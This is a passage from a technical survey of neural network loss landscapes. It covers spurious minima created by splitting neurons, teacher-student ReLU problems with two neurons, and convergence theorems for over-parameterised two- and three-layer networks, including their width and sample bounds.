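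Here H is the second derivative with respect to w of E[r(x) max{0, w·x}], where r is the student's output minus the teacher's, held fixed. It corresponds to the inner Hessian that Ding and colleagues use for smooth activations. For a unit vector u perpendicular to w, uᵀHu is proportional to the average of r(x)(u·x)² over the inputs with w·x = 0. Splitting the neuron therefore creates a descent direction if the student's output is too low, on average, over these inputs.

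From the closed form of the loss, the average eigenvalue of H has the same sign as

Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ sin θ(w, wⱼ) − Σⱼ ‖vⱼ‖ sin θ(w, vⱼ),

where θ(a, b) is the angle between a and b. At the six-neuron minimum, this comes to about −0.24 for the neuron that points the wrong way and −0.32 for each of the others. Splitting any of the six neurons therefore turns the minimum into a strict saddle.

Safran and colleagues proved the general statement that if a student of the teacher's width is at a spurious minimum, splitting one neuron creates a direction of negative curvature, provided the student's weight vectors are not too long. Length matters because long student neurons make the first sum in the formula above larger. Safran and colleagues checked their technical conditions empirically, because the theory does not guarantee that every spurious minimum meets them.

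Extra neurons also make the global minima harder to approach. Safran and colleagues proved that when the student and teacher have equal widths, the loss is strongly convex near each global minimum, with curvature of at least some positive constant. If the student has any extra neurons, the loss is not even convex there. The split also explains this, because at a global minimum r is zero everywhere, so H is zero and the loss has no curvature in the splitting direction. If another student neuron is slightly too short, r becomes negative on the kink and so does the curvature, however close the minimum is.

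The missing curvature slows the last phase of training. If two student neurons each start as half of a teacher neuron of length 1 and move a small distance s to opposite sides, the loss rises by only about 0.42s³. Under gradient flow, s then shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and the loss falls as 1/t³ instead of exponentially. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least a constant times the loss, also fails. Safran and colleagues still obtained an optimisation guarantee from a weaker property, that in most directions around a global minimum the gradient step leads back towards it.

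### Minima sorted by neurons that point the wrong way

A wider student can also have new local minima that don't come from splitting the neurons of a narrower one. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) maps these numerically. It tracks the inner products between neurons instead of the weights. These inner products determine the loss and follow a closed set of differential equations under gradient flow. Local minima are stable resting points of these equations. At the minima the paper found, some student neurons point in the opposite direction to a teacher neuron, and all the others are roughly aligned with one.

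When the student and teacher have the same width and all neurons within each group behave alike, the conditions for a fixed point reduce to 11 equations, which Huang and colleagues solve with Newton's method. The solutions form families according to how many student neurons point the wrong way, and each family has its own loss. Runs from 10,000 random starts ended at these separate loss levels, not between them. In simulations with 196 to 784 inputs and random teachers, the levels were less sharp but did not shift.

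The table gives the share of 10,000 runs that ended in each family, for a teacher with 17 neurons.

| Student neurons | Global minimum | One wrong | Two wrong | Three wrong | Four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13.09% | 27.52% | 29.05% | 18.94% | 7.55% |
| 18 | 59.29% | 0.00% | 2.10% | 10.83% | 8.99% |
| 19 | 99.63% | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.31% | 0.00% |

One extra neuron removes the family with a single wrong neuron, and Huang and colleagues found no stable solution of that kind at this width. Families with two or more wrong neurons remain. The row for 18 student neurons adds up to only 81%. Huang and colleagues show examples with five and six wrong neurons at that width, and such solutions probably account for much of the rest.

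At the surviving minima, the extra neuron contributes to the network's output. When Huang and colleagues instead added a neuron with zero weights to an equal-width minimum and gave the weights a small random push, gradient flow moved the network away from that point. Safran and Shamir's smallest example with an extra neuron has 8 teacher and 9 student neurons. Seven student neurons nearly match seven teacher neurons, and the other two have small weights and point roughly opposite to the eighth. Those two point in different directions, so they are not copies of one neuron. This example shows that a minimum with only one mismatched teacher neuron, the simplest kind, can survive an extra neuron at that size, even though none of the 10,000 runs with 17 teacher neurons got stuck in one.

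The extra neuron also changes the shape of the minima. When the student and teacher have equal width, minima that differ only in the order of their neurons lie in separate basins, with higher loss between them. With one extra neuron, Huang and colleagues connected such minima by paths of constant loss, so the isolated points had merged into flat sets.

In a second table in the same paper, 77.50% of gradient descent runs with 19 student neurons reached the global minimum, compared with 99.63% in the first table. Both figures come from 10,000 random starts, so chance cannot explain the gap. The first table sorts the end states by the number of wrong neurons. The second compares training algorithms by how many runs reached the global minimum, and its caption mentions a limit of 12 million steps. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference or give the loss at which they count a run as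 successful in the second table.

The remaining 22% of runs were probably unfinished or misclassified rather than trapped. Safran and Shamir trained networks with the same pair of widths until the gradient almost vanished, and none of their 1,000 runs ended at a spurious minimum. In Huang and colleagues' second table, runs that also trained the output weights succeeded 99.48% of the time.

Other figures for over-parameterised students are uncertain too. For 18 student neurons, the same paper gives success rates of 59.29%, 64.18% and 57.50% in three tables. For 12 teacher and 13 student neurons, it reports that 5.74% of runs ended at local minima, while Safran and Shamir verified this for 0.3%. The two papers agree closely when the student and teacher have equal width. With 20 neurons each, 94.76% and 94% of runs ended at spurious minima.

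The noise of SGD does not help in this setting. If each step uses a fresh example and the step size shrinks as the input dimension grows, SGD follows the same path as gradient flow and ends at the same minima. Constraining the weights makes training worse. When Huang and colleagues held every student neuron at a fixed length, the two surplus neurons of a 19-neuron student could not shrink to zero, and the lowest loss was 0.355. When they also kept the neurons perpendicular, a student with 17 neurons learned none of the teacher's directions. Ben Arous and colleagues analysed an algorithm that succeeds with a similar constraint for squared activations, but that success does not carry over to ReLU.

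### Two neurons learning from two

In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) study a two-neuron student learning from a teacher with two neurons whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at most 90° apart. They prove that every critical point at which both student neurons have non-zero weights is either a global minimum or a strict saddle.

Apart from the global minima, there are four kinds of critical point. Three lie on the bisector, the line halfway between the two teacher neurons. When the teacher neurons are at 90°, a student with all weights at zero has loss 0.659, and the formulas of Li and colleagues give the following values for the critical points.

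| Position of the two student neurons | Lengths | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both along the bisector | Add up to 1.51 | 0.089 |
| One along the bisector, one opposite | 1.51 and 0.10 | 0.086 |
| Both opposite to the bisector | Add up to 0.10 | 0.657 |
| 29° from the bisector, on either side of the teachers' plane | 0.85 each | 0.074 |

The last kind needs at least three input dimensions.

Li and colleagues first show that the parts of the two student neurons outside the teachers' plane must be parallel, which reduces the problem to three dimensions. If either neuron has a part outside the plane, neither can have a component along v₁ − v₂, the direction that separates the teachers. This leaves two planar problems, one in the teachers' plane and one in a plane that contains the bisector and a perpendicular direction. They solve both and find a direction of negative curvature at every critical point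 that is not a global minimum.

The theorem excludes points where a student neuron is zero, because the loss has a kink there, but these points cannot be local minima either. If one student neuron is zero, the other is optimal only if its length is below 2. The teacher neurons' lengths add up to 2, so the student's output is then too low on average, and growing the zero neuron in some direction lowers the loss.

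#### Collapse, escape and split

Training from small weights passes close to one of these saddles. While the student neurons are short, they hardly affect each other, and each moves to increase its correlation with the teacher's output. For a given length, a neuron has the highest correlation when it lies along the bisector, so both turn towards it. The correlation alone would never separate them. Li and colleagues prove that the correlation is highest when all student neurons lie on the average teacher direction, for any number of student neurons and any number of teacher neurons that meet at equal angles of at most 90°.

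Once both neurons lie on the bisector, their total length approaches 1.51 and comes within 1% of it after about 4.6 units of time. The network is then close to the saddle where both neurons are identical, and the loss levels off near 0.089.

The neurons now repel each other. For teachers at 90°, the Hessian at this saddle has an eigenvalue of −0.60 in the direction that moves the two neurons apart within the teachers' plane, and −0.30 in any direction that moves them apart perpendicular to that plane. The split towards the teachers therefore grows twice as fast and normally dominates. If it starts too small compared with the other splits, the neurons may first approach the saddle outside the plane.

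#### What they prove about time

The strongest convergence result shows that gradient flow converges to a global minimum from all starting weights except a set with zero volume, whatever their scale. Along the way, it never brings a neuron to zero. Like the earlier theorem on random starting points, this result gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

In the first phase, gradient flow from a small Gaussian start comes within any chosen distance of the saddle in a bounded time that does not depend on the input dimension d. The probability of this approaches 1 exponentially fast as d grows.

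For the escape, Li and colleagues prove a formula under extra conditions. Let r be the average length of the two student neurons at the start, a the initial difference between them along v₁ − v₂, and μ the size of the most negative eigenvalue at the saddle. The time until the neurons have moved a fixed small distance off the bisector is then, up to a constant,

(1/μ) ln(r^μ/a).

The factor r^μ accounts for how much the difference between the neurons grows on the way to the saddle. While their lengths grow from r to order 1, the difference grows by a factor of about r^(−μ). For example, with μ = 0.60 and neurons that start at length 0.001, the lengths grow about 750-fold and the difference about 50-fold. The angle between the neurons therefore shrinks by a factor of about 15, which is the collapse.

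If the starting weights are Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the teachers are at 90°, the formula becomes about 0.68 ln(1/σ) + ½ ln d. Raising the input dimension from 100 to 10,000 adds only 2.3 units of time. The escape time is logarithmic, as expected from the theorems on strict saddles, and depends on the dimension through the size of the initial split.

The conditions are restrictive. The starting weights must be much smaller than 1/d, and the two neurons must have comparable lengths. Both neurons must also start on the bisector's side, and on opposite sides of the bisector in the teachers' plane. The sign conditions alone exclude seven out of eight Gaussian starts. Li and colleagues list proving a bound that holds with high probability from a random start as an open problem. In their simulations with σ = 10⁻⁴ and without the sign conditions, the escape time rose in proportion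 to ln d, with fitted slopes such as 0.48 and 0.55, close to the predicted ½. The time from the escape to the global minimum hardly depended on d.

### Minima that survive at every width

The good landscape of the two-neuron problem does not extend to every teacher with three neurons. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) study a problem with two inputs and a teacher with three neurons of length 1 at 0°, 150° and 240°. They prove that the loss has a spurious local minimum for every student with three or more neurons. The student trains both its input and output weights, and its output weights are all positive at these minima. The proof is written in Lean and checked by computer.

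For three student neurons, the proof follows the method of Safran and Shamir. The loss is strongly convex in a small box and its gradient almost vanishes at the centre, so the box contains a minimum. Splitting the third student neuron turns this minimum into minima for wider students. The quantity H from the splitting formula is positive at that neuron, so dividing it into any number of parallel copies never creates a direction in which the loss decreases. The condition of Safran and colleagues has to exclude this case. The theorem proves only that the minima exist and does not estimate how often gradient descent ends at them.

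Extra neurons in this setting often end up as duplicates. With two inputs, a critical point where all output weights are positive has at most twice as many distinct neuron directions as the teacher has neurons. So if the teacher has three neurons, a student with 1,000 uses at most six directions at any such point.

The classification of split neurons by Ding and colleagues leads to a similar result for smooth activations and finite training sets. If the inner Hessian of one neuron at a spurious minimum has only positive eigenvalues, splitting that neuron into copies with positive shares gives a spurious minimum at every larger width, because the rule for two copies extends to any number.

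When the copies move slightly, their average movement, weighted by their shares, corresponds to a movement of the original neuron. That movement cannot lower the loss, because the narrow network is at a minimum, and the spread of the copies around their average can only raise the loss. Having more neurons than training examples does not prevent this. The copies all produce the same output on every example, so the matrix J of output derivatives can lack the independent rows that would make every critical point a global minimum.

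Very wide networks have flat directions at every critical point. In *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Cooper (2020) considers networks with smooth activations whose hidden layers all have more neurons than there are training examples. At any critical point, the Hessian has at least (m + 1 − n)b zero eigenvalues, where m is the number of neurons in the last hidden layer, n is the number of examples and b is the number of outputs. With 200 neurons, 100 examples and one output, there are at least 101. This is because each output has m + 1 weights, counting its bias, and only n predictions to keep fixed. No local minimum is isolated in such a network, but a flat valley can still have a higher loss than the global minimum.

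Cooper also finds spurious second-order critical points at every width in networks with at least three hidden layers and a smooth activation that is zero at zero. If the last weight matrix and two earlier ones are zero, along with the biases after the first of these, the network outputs a constant. With the best output bias, such a point is critical, and for a network with one output, its Hessian has one positive eigenvalue and the rest are zero. These points resemble the origin of a deep linear network, and the theorems on escaping strict saddles do not apply to them.

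Where extra width fails, a change to the network can work. Zimmermann and colleagues add a skip connection, a trainable linear term b·x that goes straight from the input to the output. Since max{0, z} = ½z + ½|z|, the loss without the skip connection is the loss of a network with activation ½|z| plus

⅛‖Σᵢ sᵢwᵢ − Σⱼ tⱼvⱼ‖²,

where w and v are now unit vectors, and s and t are the neurons' sizes. This second term makes the student match the linear part of the teacher with its neurons alone, which is the balance that keeps the wrong-way neuron in place at the six-neuron minimum. A skip connection can supply any linear part, so the term disappears.

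They prove that with the skip connection, there are no spurious local minima with non-negative student output weights if the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher, the teacher's output weights are positive, and the teacher's weight vectors lie in a common plane. This covers the teacher with weight vectors at 0°, 150° and 240°. They conjecture that the vectors need not lie in a plane, but their proof relies on the order of directions around a circle, and they know of no substitute in higher dimensions. The theorem therefore does not cover the six-neuron teacher of Safran and Shamir, whose weight vectors are perpendicular.

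## Wide ReLU networks: a theorem for two layers and one for three

For some teacher networks, a ReLU network has spurious local minima at every width, so no theorem can rule them out over the whole weight space. A guarantee can still cover the region that training passes through. In a very wide network, this region lies close to the random starting weights, and the loss has no saddles there. If the weights move further, they can encounter saddles, and a proof then requires the theorems on noisy gradient descent.

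### Training without meeting a saddle

Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, study a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max{0, wᵣ·x},

and the squared loss on n examples whose inputs have length 1. The output weights aᵣ are random signs and stay fixed. The weight vectors wᵣ start as standard Gaussian vectors, and gradient descent trains only these.

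Du and colleagues follow the vector u of the n predictions instead of the weights. Under gradient flow,

du/dt = H(y − u),

where y is the vector of labels. Entry (i, j) of H is xᵢ·xⱼ times the share of neurons that are active on both examples, meaning that their weighted input is not negative. H is the matrix JJᵀ from the first section. If its smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t).

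The proof that the eigenvalue stays that large has three steps.

1. In a wide network, the starting H is close to its average over random starts. The smallest eigenvalue of that average is λ₀, which is positive if no two inputs are parallel.
2. While the error shrinks exponentially, no neuron moves further than √n‖y − u(0)‖/(λ₀√m) in total.
3. H changes only when a neuron switches between active and inactive on an example. A neuron that moves at most R can switch only if |w·x| was below R at the start, which holds for a share of at most about 0.8R of the neurons.

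For large m, the neurons therefore move too little to change H much, and the error keeps shrinking. These small movements are enough to fit the data because their effects add up. At the start, the m terms have random signs and mostly cancel, but if every neuron moves by c/√m in a helpful direction, the output changes by about c/2, however large m is.

For a failure probability of δ, the proof requires a width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³). Since λ₀ is at most ½, its value for perpendicular inputs, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.1 require at least 1.6 × 10²² neurons, ignoring constants. The bound is larger for similar inputs. For two inputs at an angle of 10°, λ₀ is 0.035, and the required width is about 40,000 times that for perpendicular inputs. In a small test with 1,000 random inputs, Du and colleagues found that wider networks trained faster, fewer of their neurons switched on or off, and their weights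 moved less, as the proof predicts.

*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) extends the result to ReLU networks with any number of layers L. If every pair of inputs is at least a distance s apart, and the width exceeds a polynomial in n, L and 1/s, gradient descent on the hidden weights reaches training loss ε with high probability. The number of steps is also polynomial in n, L and 1/s, and grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. SGD has a similar guarantee.

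Allen-Zhu, Li and Song's main lemma bounds the gradient from below in a small ball around the starting weights. For a network with one output, the squared length of the gradient everywhere in the ball is at least a constant times (sm/n²) times the loss. The ball therefore contains no critical point with positive loss, and gradient descent converges before it can leave the ball. In a ball of this kind, the network nearly matches its first-order expansion, so training stays in the linearised regime. They acknowledge that their polynomials are large and might not apply to practical networks, and attribute most of the size to a worst-case treatment of ReLU's kinks.

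These theorems cover only the training loss. They restrict the size of the labels but not their content, so they hold even for random labels, which no network could predict on new inputs. The hidden neurons also barely change during training, so the network keeps nearly the same features it started with.

### Good critical points almost everywhere

A landscape result can hold far from initialisation and at much smaller widths. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) considers networks with analytic activations such as tanh and GELU, including some transformers. If one suitable layer has more neurons than the number of examples times the number of outputs, then for almost every set of inputs, every critical point of the squared loss outside a certain set of zero volume is a global minimum. With 1,000 examples and 10 outputs, that layer needs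 more than 10,000 neurons, but the other layers can be narrow.

This holds because the rows of J are linearly independent outside that set, which is the condition from the first section. An analytic function that is non-zero at one point is non-zero everywhere except on a set of zero volume, so it is enough to find one setting of the weights where the determinant of JJᵀ is non-zero. ReLU is not analytic, so the argument does not cover it.

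This result does not guarantee convergence, because all spurious critical points lie in the excluded set and gradient descent can approach them from outside. In the two-weight network, the excluded set is just the origin, and almost every run avoids it. Spurious minima created by splitting a neuron are a bigger problem, because they can lie in the excluded set and every run that starts close enough to one stays near it.

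Wang proves that gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches a region where the gradient is small from almost every starting point. The loss shrinks at each step by a factor that depends on the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ. That eigenvalue is positive at every step but can tend to zero, in which case the loss may level off above zero.

### The two-layer theorem

A different 2018 paper by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, on learning and generalisation, concerns the population loss. Its theorems allow any distribution of inputs of length 1. They compare the trained network with the best function in a target class, which for one output and two layers consists of the functions

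f*(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(uᵢ·x)(vᵢ·x).

The sum has p terms, the uᵢ and vᵢ are unit vectors, each aᵢ is at most 1 in absolute value, and the φᵢ are smooth. This class includes ordinary two-layer networks with smooth activations, because the inputs have a constant last coordinate that vᵢ can select.

OPT is the population loss of the best target. It is zero if the labels follow a target exactly, and positive if they are noisy or no target fits. The loss must be convex in the network's output and must not change too fast. The cross-entropy loss meets both conditions, as does the squared loss when the labels are bounded.

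The learner is a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons. SGD trains only the hidden weights W, one example at a time, while the biases and output weights stay at their random starting values. If m is large enough, the population loss averaged over the training steps is at most OPT + ε. The number of steps, and so of examples, is about

T = C²p²/ε²,

up to logarithms, where C measures the complexity of the target's activations.

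This proof also involves no saddle points. The neurons move so little during training that the proof can treat their activation patterns as fixed at their starting values. With the patterns fixed, the output is linear in W, so the loss is convex in W. A network with loss close to OPT exists near the start, so the gradient is non-zero at any point along the way with a clearly higher loss.

Convexity also explains why T does not grow with the width, apart from logarithms. After T steps of size η, SGD on a convex loss has an average excess loss of about D²/(ηT), where D is the distance from the start to the good network. Here D² is proportional to C²p²/(ε²m) and η to 1/(εm). The width m cancels because a wider network has a good solution closer to its start but takes smaller steps. This leaves C²p²/(εT), which equals ε for the value of T above.

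### Which activations count as simple

Allen-Zhu and colleagues measure the complexity of an activation by its Taylor series φ(z) = Σ cᵢzⁱ. Let K be a large constant and R the range of inputs that matters. One measure governs the number of examples in the two-layer theorem, and the other governs the width:

C_s(φ, R) = K Σ (i + 1)^1.75 Rⁱ|cᵢ|

C_ε(φ, R) = Σ [(KR)ⁱ + (KR√(log(1/ε)/i))ⁱ] |cᵢ|

The two-layer theorem uses R = 1, and the C in its number of steps is C_s(φ, 1), where φ is the most complex activation in the target.

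| Target activation | C_s(φ, 1) | C_ε(φ, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| sin, cos, exponential, low-degree polynomial | Constant | Grows more slowly than 1/ε |
| Sigmoid, tanh | Constant | At most polynomial in 1/ε |
| Smooth approximation of ReLU with error ε | No useful bound | 2 to a power of order 1/ε |

The constants are too large for the width bound to be useful numerically. Allen-Zhu and colleagues give 10⁴ as an example of K. For sin z, the sum in C_s is then only 5.4, but the first part of C_ε is sinh(10⁴), which exceeds 10⁴³⁴². This counts as a constant in the theorem because it does not depend on p or ε. The theorem does establish that the required size grows polynomially.

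### The three-layer theorem

With one output, the targets for three-layer networks have the form

f*(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ Φᵢ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼ φⱼ(uⱼ·x)) · (Σⱼ βᵢⱼ ψⱼ(vⱼ·x)),

where i runs over p₁ terms and each inner sum has p₂ terms. All the functions Φᵢ, φⱼ and ψⱼ are smooth, and the weights are bounded as in the two-layer class. Each term multiplies a composite function of the input by another non-linear function of the input. Ordinary three-layer networks are a special case. Allen-Zhu and colleagues give cos(100u·x)·e^(100v·x) as an example that a three-layer network can learn with resources polynomial in 1/ε, while they know of no way to do so with two layers.

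The learner is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of m neurons each. Its weight matrices W and V are trainable, and its biases and output weights stay at their random starting values. For any constant γ up to ¼ and any ε₀ up to 0.01, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 99% that the trained network's population loss is at most

(1 + γ)OPT + ε₀.

If OPT is 0.1, γ is 0.25 and ε₀ is 0.01, the bound on the loss is 0.135. If the labels follow a target exactly, the bound is just ε₀.

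The width must exceed a polynomial in 1/ε₀, the size of the target and the composed complexity C_ε(Φ, √p₂·C_ε(φ, 1)). The composition reflects that Φ receives the outputs of the first-layer functions. The number of examples must be at least the square of

C_ε(Φ, √p₂·C_ε(φ, 1)) · C_ε(φ, 1) · p₁√p₂/ε₀,

up to logarithms. Halving ε₀ therefore roughly quadruples the number of examples, but widening the network adds only logarithmic factors. The number of training steps is polynomial in the width, with an unspecified power.

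The three-layer proof differs from the two-layer one because it must track the product of the changes in W and V. The linearised regime omits this product. Including it makes the loss non-convex even when the pattern of active neurons stays fixed. The pattern can also change during training. On one input, up to about m^0.999 neurons in the second hidden layer can switch, or 9,908 when m = 10,000, and these switches can shift the output by about m^0.499, or 99. Restoring the starting pattern after training would make the network's output meaningless.

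Instead of convexity, the proof uses a lemma: at any point on the training path where the loss is too high, either the loss curves downward in some direction or shrinking the whole network lowers it. The path therefore contains essentially no bad second-order critical points, and a 2015 theorem by Ge and colleagues shows that noisy SGD escapes the saddle points.

### The training algorithm

The algorithm trains the changes W′ and V′, which start at zero, from the random starting matrices W₀ and V₀. It also multiplies the network's output by a factor λ, which starts at 1. Each step of SGD works as follows:

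1. Draw one training example, and add fresh Gaussian noise to all trainable weights.
2. Draw a random sign for each neuron in the first hidden layer. Multiply the changes in that neuron's incoming and outgoing weights by this sign.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss plus a regulariser, which is a penalty on the size of W′ and V′.
4. Update W′ and V′ with this gradient and some additional Gaussian noise.

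After a fixed number of steps, the algorithm multiplies λ by 1 − η and starts another round. By the end, λ has fallen to some power of ε₀/log m. The algorithm then samples one final set of signs, samples the weight noise about 1/ε₀² times and keeps the noise sample with the lowest training loss.

The weight noise in item 1 smooths the loss. For example, averaging max{0, z + ρ} over standard Gaussian noise ρ gives a function with second derivative 0.40 at z = 0 and 0.24 at z = ±1. In the algorithm, at m = 10,000, the standard deviation of the noise is about 1% of that of the starting weights in W₀, but 91% in V₀.

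The random signs isolate the product of the two changes. Each sign appears twice in this product, so the signs cancel. A term with only one of the changes contains each sign once, so it averages to zero. Without the signs, Allen-Zhu and colleagues can prove the theorem only if the number of examples also grows as m^1.5, which is still fewer examples than weights. At m = 10,000, for example, m^1.5 is a million, while V alone has 100 million weights.

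The regulariser penalises the sum of the squared entries of V′ and, for W′, the sum over neurons of the fourth power of the length of each neuron's change. The fourth power makes the penalty smaller when the change is spread over many neurons. A total squared change of 1 gives a penalty of 0.0001 if 10,000 neurons share it equally, and 1 if it is all in one neuron.

Gradually reducing λ acts as weight decay. Allen-Zhu and colleagues explain that SGD easily adds information to a network, but that false information from random steps or the non-convex landscape is hard to remove. Scaling the network down gradually removes this false information.

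They consider most of these additions unnecessary in practice. SGD from a random start already has noise, so they believe training needs neither the weight noise nor the noise in the updates. They write that the random signs, which resemble dropout (a common technique that switches off random neurons), can also be removed. They suspect the regulariser is unnecessary too, because randomness in the data spreads the changes over the neurons anyway. They do not suggest removing weight decay, which is standard in practice.

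### A test on synthetic data

The experiments use random inputs with four coordinates, scaled to length 1, and the target

(sin 3x₁ + sin 3x₂ + sin 3x₃ − 2)² · cos 7x₄.

This function belongs to the three-layer class, with Φ(z) = (z − 2)². Allen-Zhu and colleagues compared three-layer and two-layer ReLU networks with trained hidden weights, the same networks with only the last layer trained, and the neural tangent kernel of the three-layer network. They varied the width while training on 1,000 examples and, in a separate series, varied the number of examples with the width fixed at 2,000.

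The three-layer network with trained hidden weights did better than both the two-layer network and the kernel. Training the hidden layers also gave better results than training only the last layer. Allen-Zhu and colleagues ran a second comparison with tanh in place of sine and cosine.

The experiments used ordinary SGD with mini-batches of 50 examples, momentum and weight decay for 800 passes through the data, without the random signs, so they do not test the algorithm in the theorem. Allen-Zhu and colleagues chose the target to give the best contrast between two and three layers, and for each method they picked the learning rate and weight decay with the best test result. The results therefore show that a gap can exist, but not how common it is or how large it would be on real data.

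Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested the regulariser separately on the same target, training the three-layer network once with ordinary weight decay on W and once with the fourth-power penalty. The test errors were similar, though the fourth-power penalty did slightly better at width 200. They also measured how evenly the weights were spread, using a ratio that is 1 if all neurons have equal weight and m if one neuron has all of it. The ratio was about the same for both penalties, which supports their view that training spreads the weights even without the fourth-power penalty.

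A comparison on the image dataset CIFAR-10 is further evidence that the linearised regime is too weak a model of real training. A residual network (one with connections that skip layers) reached 96% accuracy, while the kernel of an infinitely wide network reached 77%.

### Limits of the theorems

The non-convex theorem does not extend beyond three layers, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues leave deeper networks as an open problem. It also relies on an explicit regulariser to control the gap between training and population loss. Practical networks often generalise without one, and only the two-layer theorem explains how they can. A later section covers theorems that use a second-order expansion for other wide networks.

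The learner uses ReLU, but the targets must be smooth, so the theorems give no useful guarantee for the ReLU teachers of the previous section. A smooth function can approximate ReLU on [−1, 1] with error ε, but the known approximations have a complexity C_ε of 2 to a power of order 1/ε. If that power is exactly 1/ε, C_ε is about 10³⁰ for an error of 0.01. Allen-Zhu and colleagues ask whether a polynomial bound is possible, and cite a result which suggests that learning ReLU could be hard for algorithms such as SGD.

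Large target weights cause a more basic problem. Giving the target's weight vectors length B instead of 1 is equivalent to replacing φ(z) by φ(Bz), which multiplies the Taylor coefficient cᵢ by Bⁱ. For a polynomial of degree q, the complexity then grows by at most a factor of B^q. For sin z, the sum in C_s is at least sinh(B), which is about 11,000 at B = 10. The number of steps in the two-layer theorem depends on the square of C_s.

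No better analysis could remove this requirement for every activation, unless a standard hardness assumption is false. When B is large, the sigmoid of Bz is almost a step function; at B = 100, it rises from 0.007 at z = −0.05 to 0.993 at z = 0.05. Learning a single sigmoid with large weights is therefore as hard as learning a half-space, a rule that labels each input by which side of a plane it lies on. Under the random K-XOR assumption, a conjecture about the hardness of random systems of logical equations, no polynomial-time algorithm can come within a polynomially small error of the best half-space when the labels can be arbitrary.

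Training is also hard in the worst case. The paper on deep networks by Allen-Zhu and colleagues cites a proof by Blum and Rivest that training a neural network is NP-complete. The guarantees for wide networks do not contradict this, because they cover learners that are much larger than the target or whose width grows with the number of examples.

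## Second-order expansions of wide two-layer networks

The random signs from the training algorithm for three-layer networks also work in a two-layer network with a smooth activation, where they isolate the second-order term of a Taylor expansion. In *Beyond Linearization*, Bai and Lee (2019) combined this technique with the theorems on escaping saddles to give a general method for training outside the linearised regime.

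Their network has m hidden neurons and fixed output weights aᵣ:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣ σ((vᵣ + wᵣ)·x)

Here vᵣ is neuron r's random starting weight vector and wᵣ is its movement during training, which starts at zero. Half of the output weights are +1 and half are −1. Each positive neuron has a negative twin with the same starting weights, so the output is exactly zero at the start. The first two terms of the expansion in the movements are

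- first order: (1/√m) Σ aᵣ σ′(vᵣ·x)(wᵣ·x),
- second order: (1/(2√m)) Σ aᵣ σ″(vᵣ·x)(wᵣ·x)².

In the linearised regime each neuron moves a distance of about m^(−1/2), and the first-order term dominates. If each neuron moves about m^(−1/4) instead, the second-order term is large enough to fit the data, but the first-order term can be larger still. Bai and Lee therefore multiply each movement by an independent random sign. The signs cancel in the second-order term, because each one gets squared, while the first-order term averages to zero. For m = 10⁸ and inputs of length 1, the terms have roughly these sizes, ignoring constants and the input dimension d:

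| Movement of each neuron | First order | Second order | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Up to 1 | Up to 0.0001 | Up to 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | Up to 100 | Up to 1 | Up to 0.01 |
| 0.01, with random signs | About 0.01 | Up to 1 | Up to 0.01 |

Training minimises the empirical loss averaged over all choices of signs, plus a penalty λ(Σ‖wᵣ‖⁴)². The sum is 1 when every neuron moves a distance of exactly m^(−1/4). Each step of noisy SGD draws new signs, so it never has to compute the average. The activation must have a Lipschitz second derivative, which excludes ReLU but allows its cube, max{z, 0}³.

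### The second-order critical points

Let W* be a set of movements for which the second-order term alone reaches training loss OPT. For losses that are convex in the output and have bounded derivatives, such as the logistic loss, Bai and Lee prove that at every W in a large ball

average curvature along W* with random signs ≤ ⟨∇L(W), W⟩ − 2(L(W) − OPT) + ε.

Curvature here means the second derivative of L along the direction. At a critical point the gradient term is zero, so if the loss is above OPT + ε/2, the right side is negative and at least one choice of signs gives a direction along which L curves downward.

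The proof for squared activations uses a vector u with Wᵀu = 0 to construct such a direction. That vector does not help here, because each neuron's squared term has a factor σ″(vᵣ·x) that varies across neurons and examples. Random signs are used instead. They reduce the positive part of the curvature to order 1/m, which keeps it from hiding the descent direction.

The downward curvature can be weak. If every neuron in W* moves a distance of m^(−1/4), the squared length of W* is √m, and the inequality guarantees a curvature of only about −2(L − OPT)/√m. This bound shrinks only polynomially in m, which is enough for a polynomial training time.

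With a suitable penalty, every second-order critical point then has a loss of at most (1 + γ)OPT + ε, for any chosen constant γ. Its movements are also at most a constant times as large as those of W*. For inputs of length 1, the width must be at least of order

(B¹² + d⁴B⁴ + d²B²⁰)/ε⁴ + d⁵B⁸/ε²,

where B⁴ bounds the sum Σ‖wᵣ‖⁴. For B = 1, d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2 × 10¹² neurons.

### How many examples the quadratic model saves

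The bound on the gap between training and population loss is proportional to B²M/√n, where n is the number of examples and M is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the inputs' second-moment matrix. M is at most 1, but it is about 1/√d if the inputs spread evenly over all directions, which reduces the required number of examples by a factor of d.

For a target (β·x)^p with evenly spread inputs of length 1 and an accuracy of ε, the bounds are, up to logarithms,

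- p²‖β‖^(2p)/ε² examples in the linearised regime,
- p³‖β‖^(2p)/(dε²) examples for the quadratic model.

For degree p = 4, dimension d = 100, ε = 0.1 and β of length 10, so that β·x is typically about 1 in size, the linearised regime needs 1.6 × 10¹¹ examples and the quadratic model needs 6.4 × 10⁹, 25 times fewer. Both numbers are far from tight, because a polynomial of degree 4 in 100 variables has only about 4.6 million coefficients, and ordinary linear regression on all its monomials would need fewer examples than either. The width bound is even worse, since B⁴ is about 6.4 × 10⁹ and the term d²B²⁰/ε⁴ alone is about 10⁵⁷.

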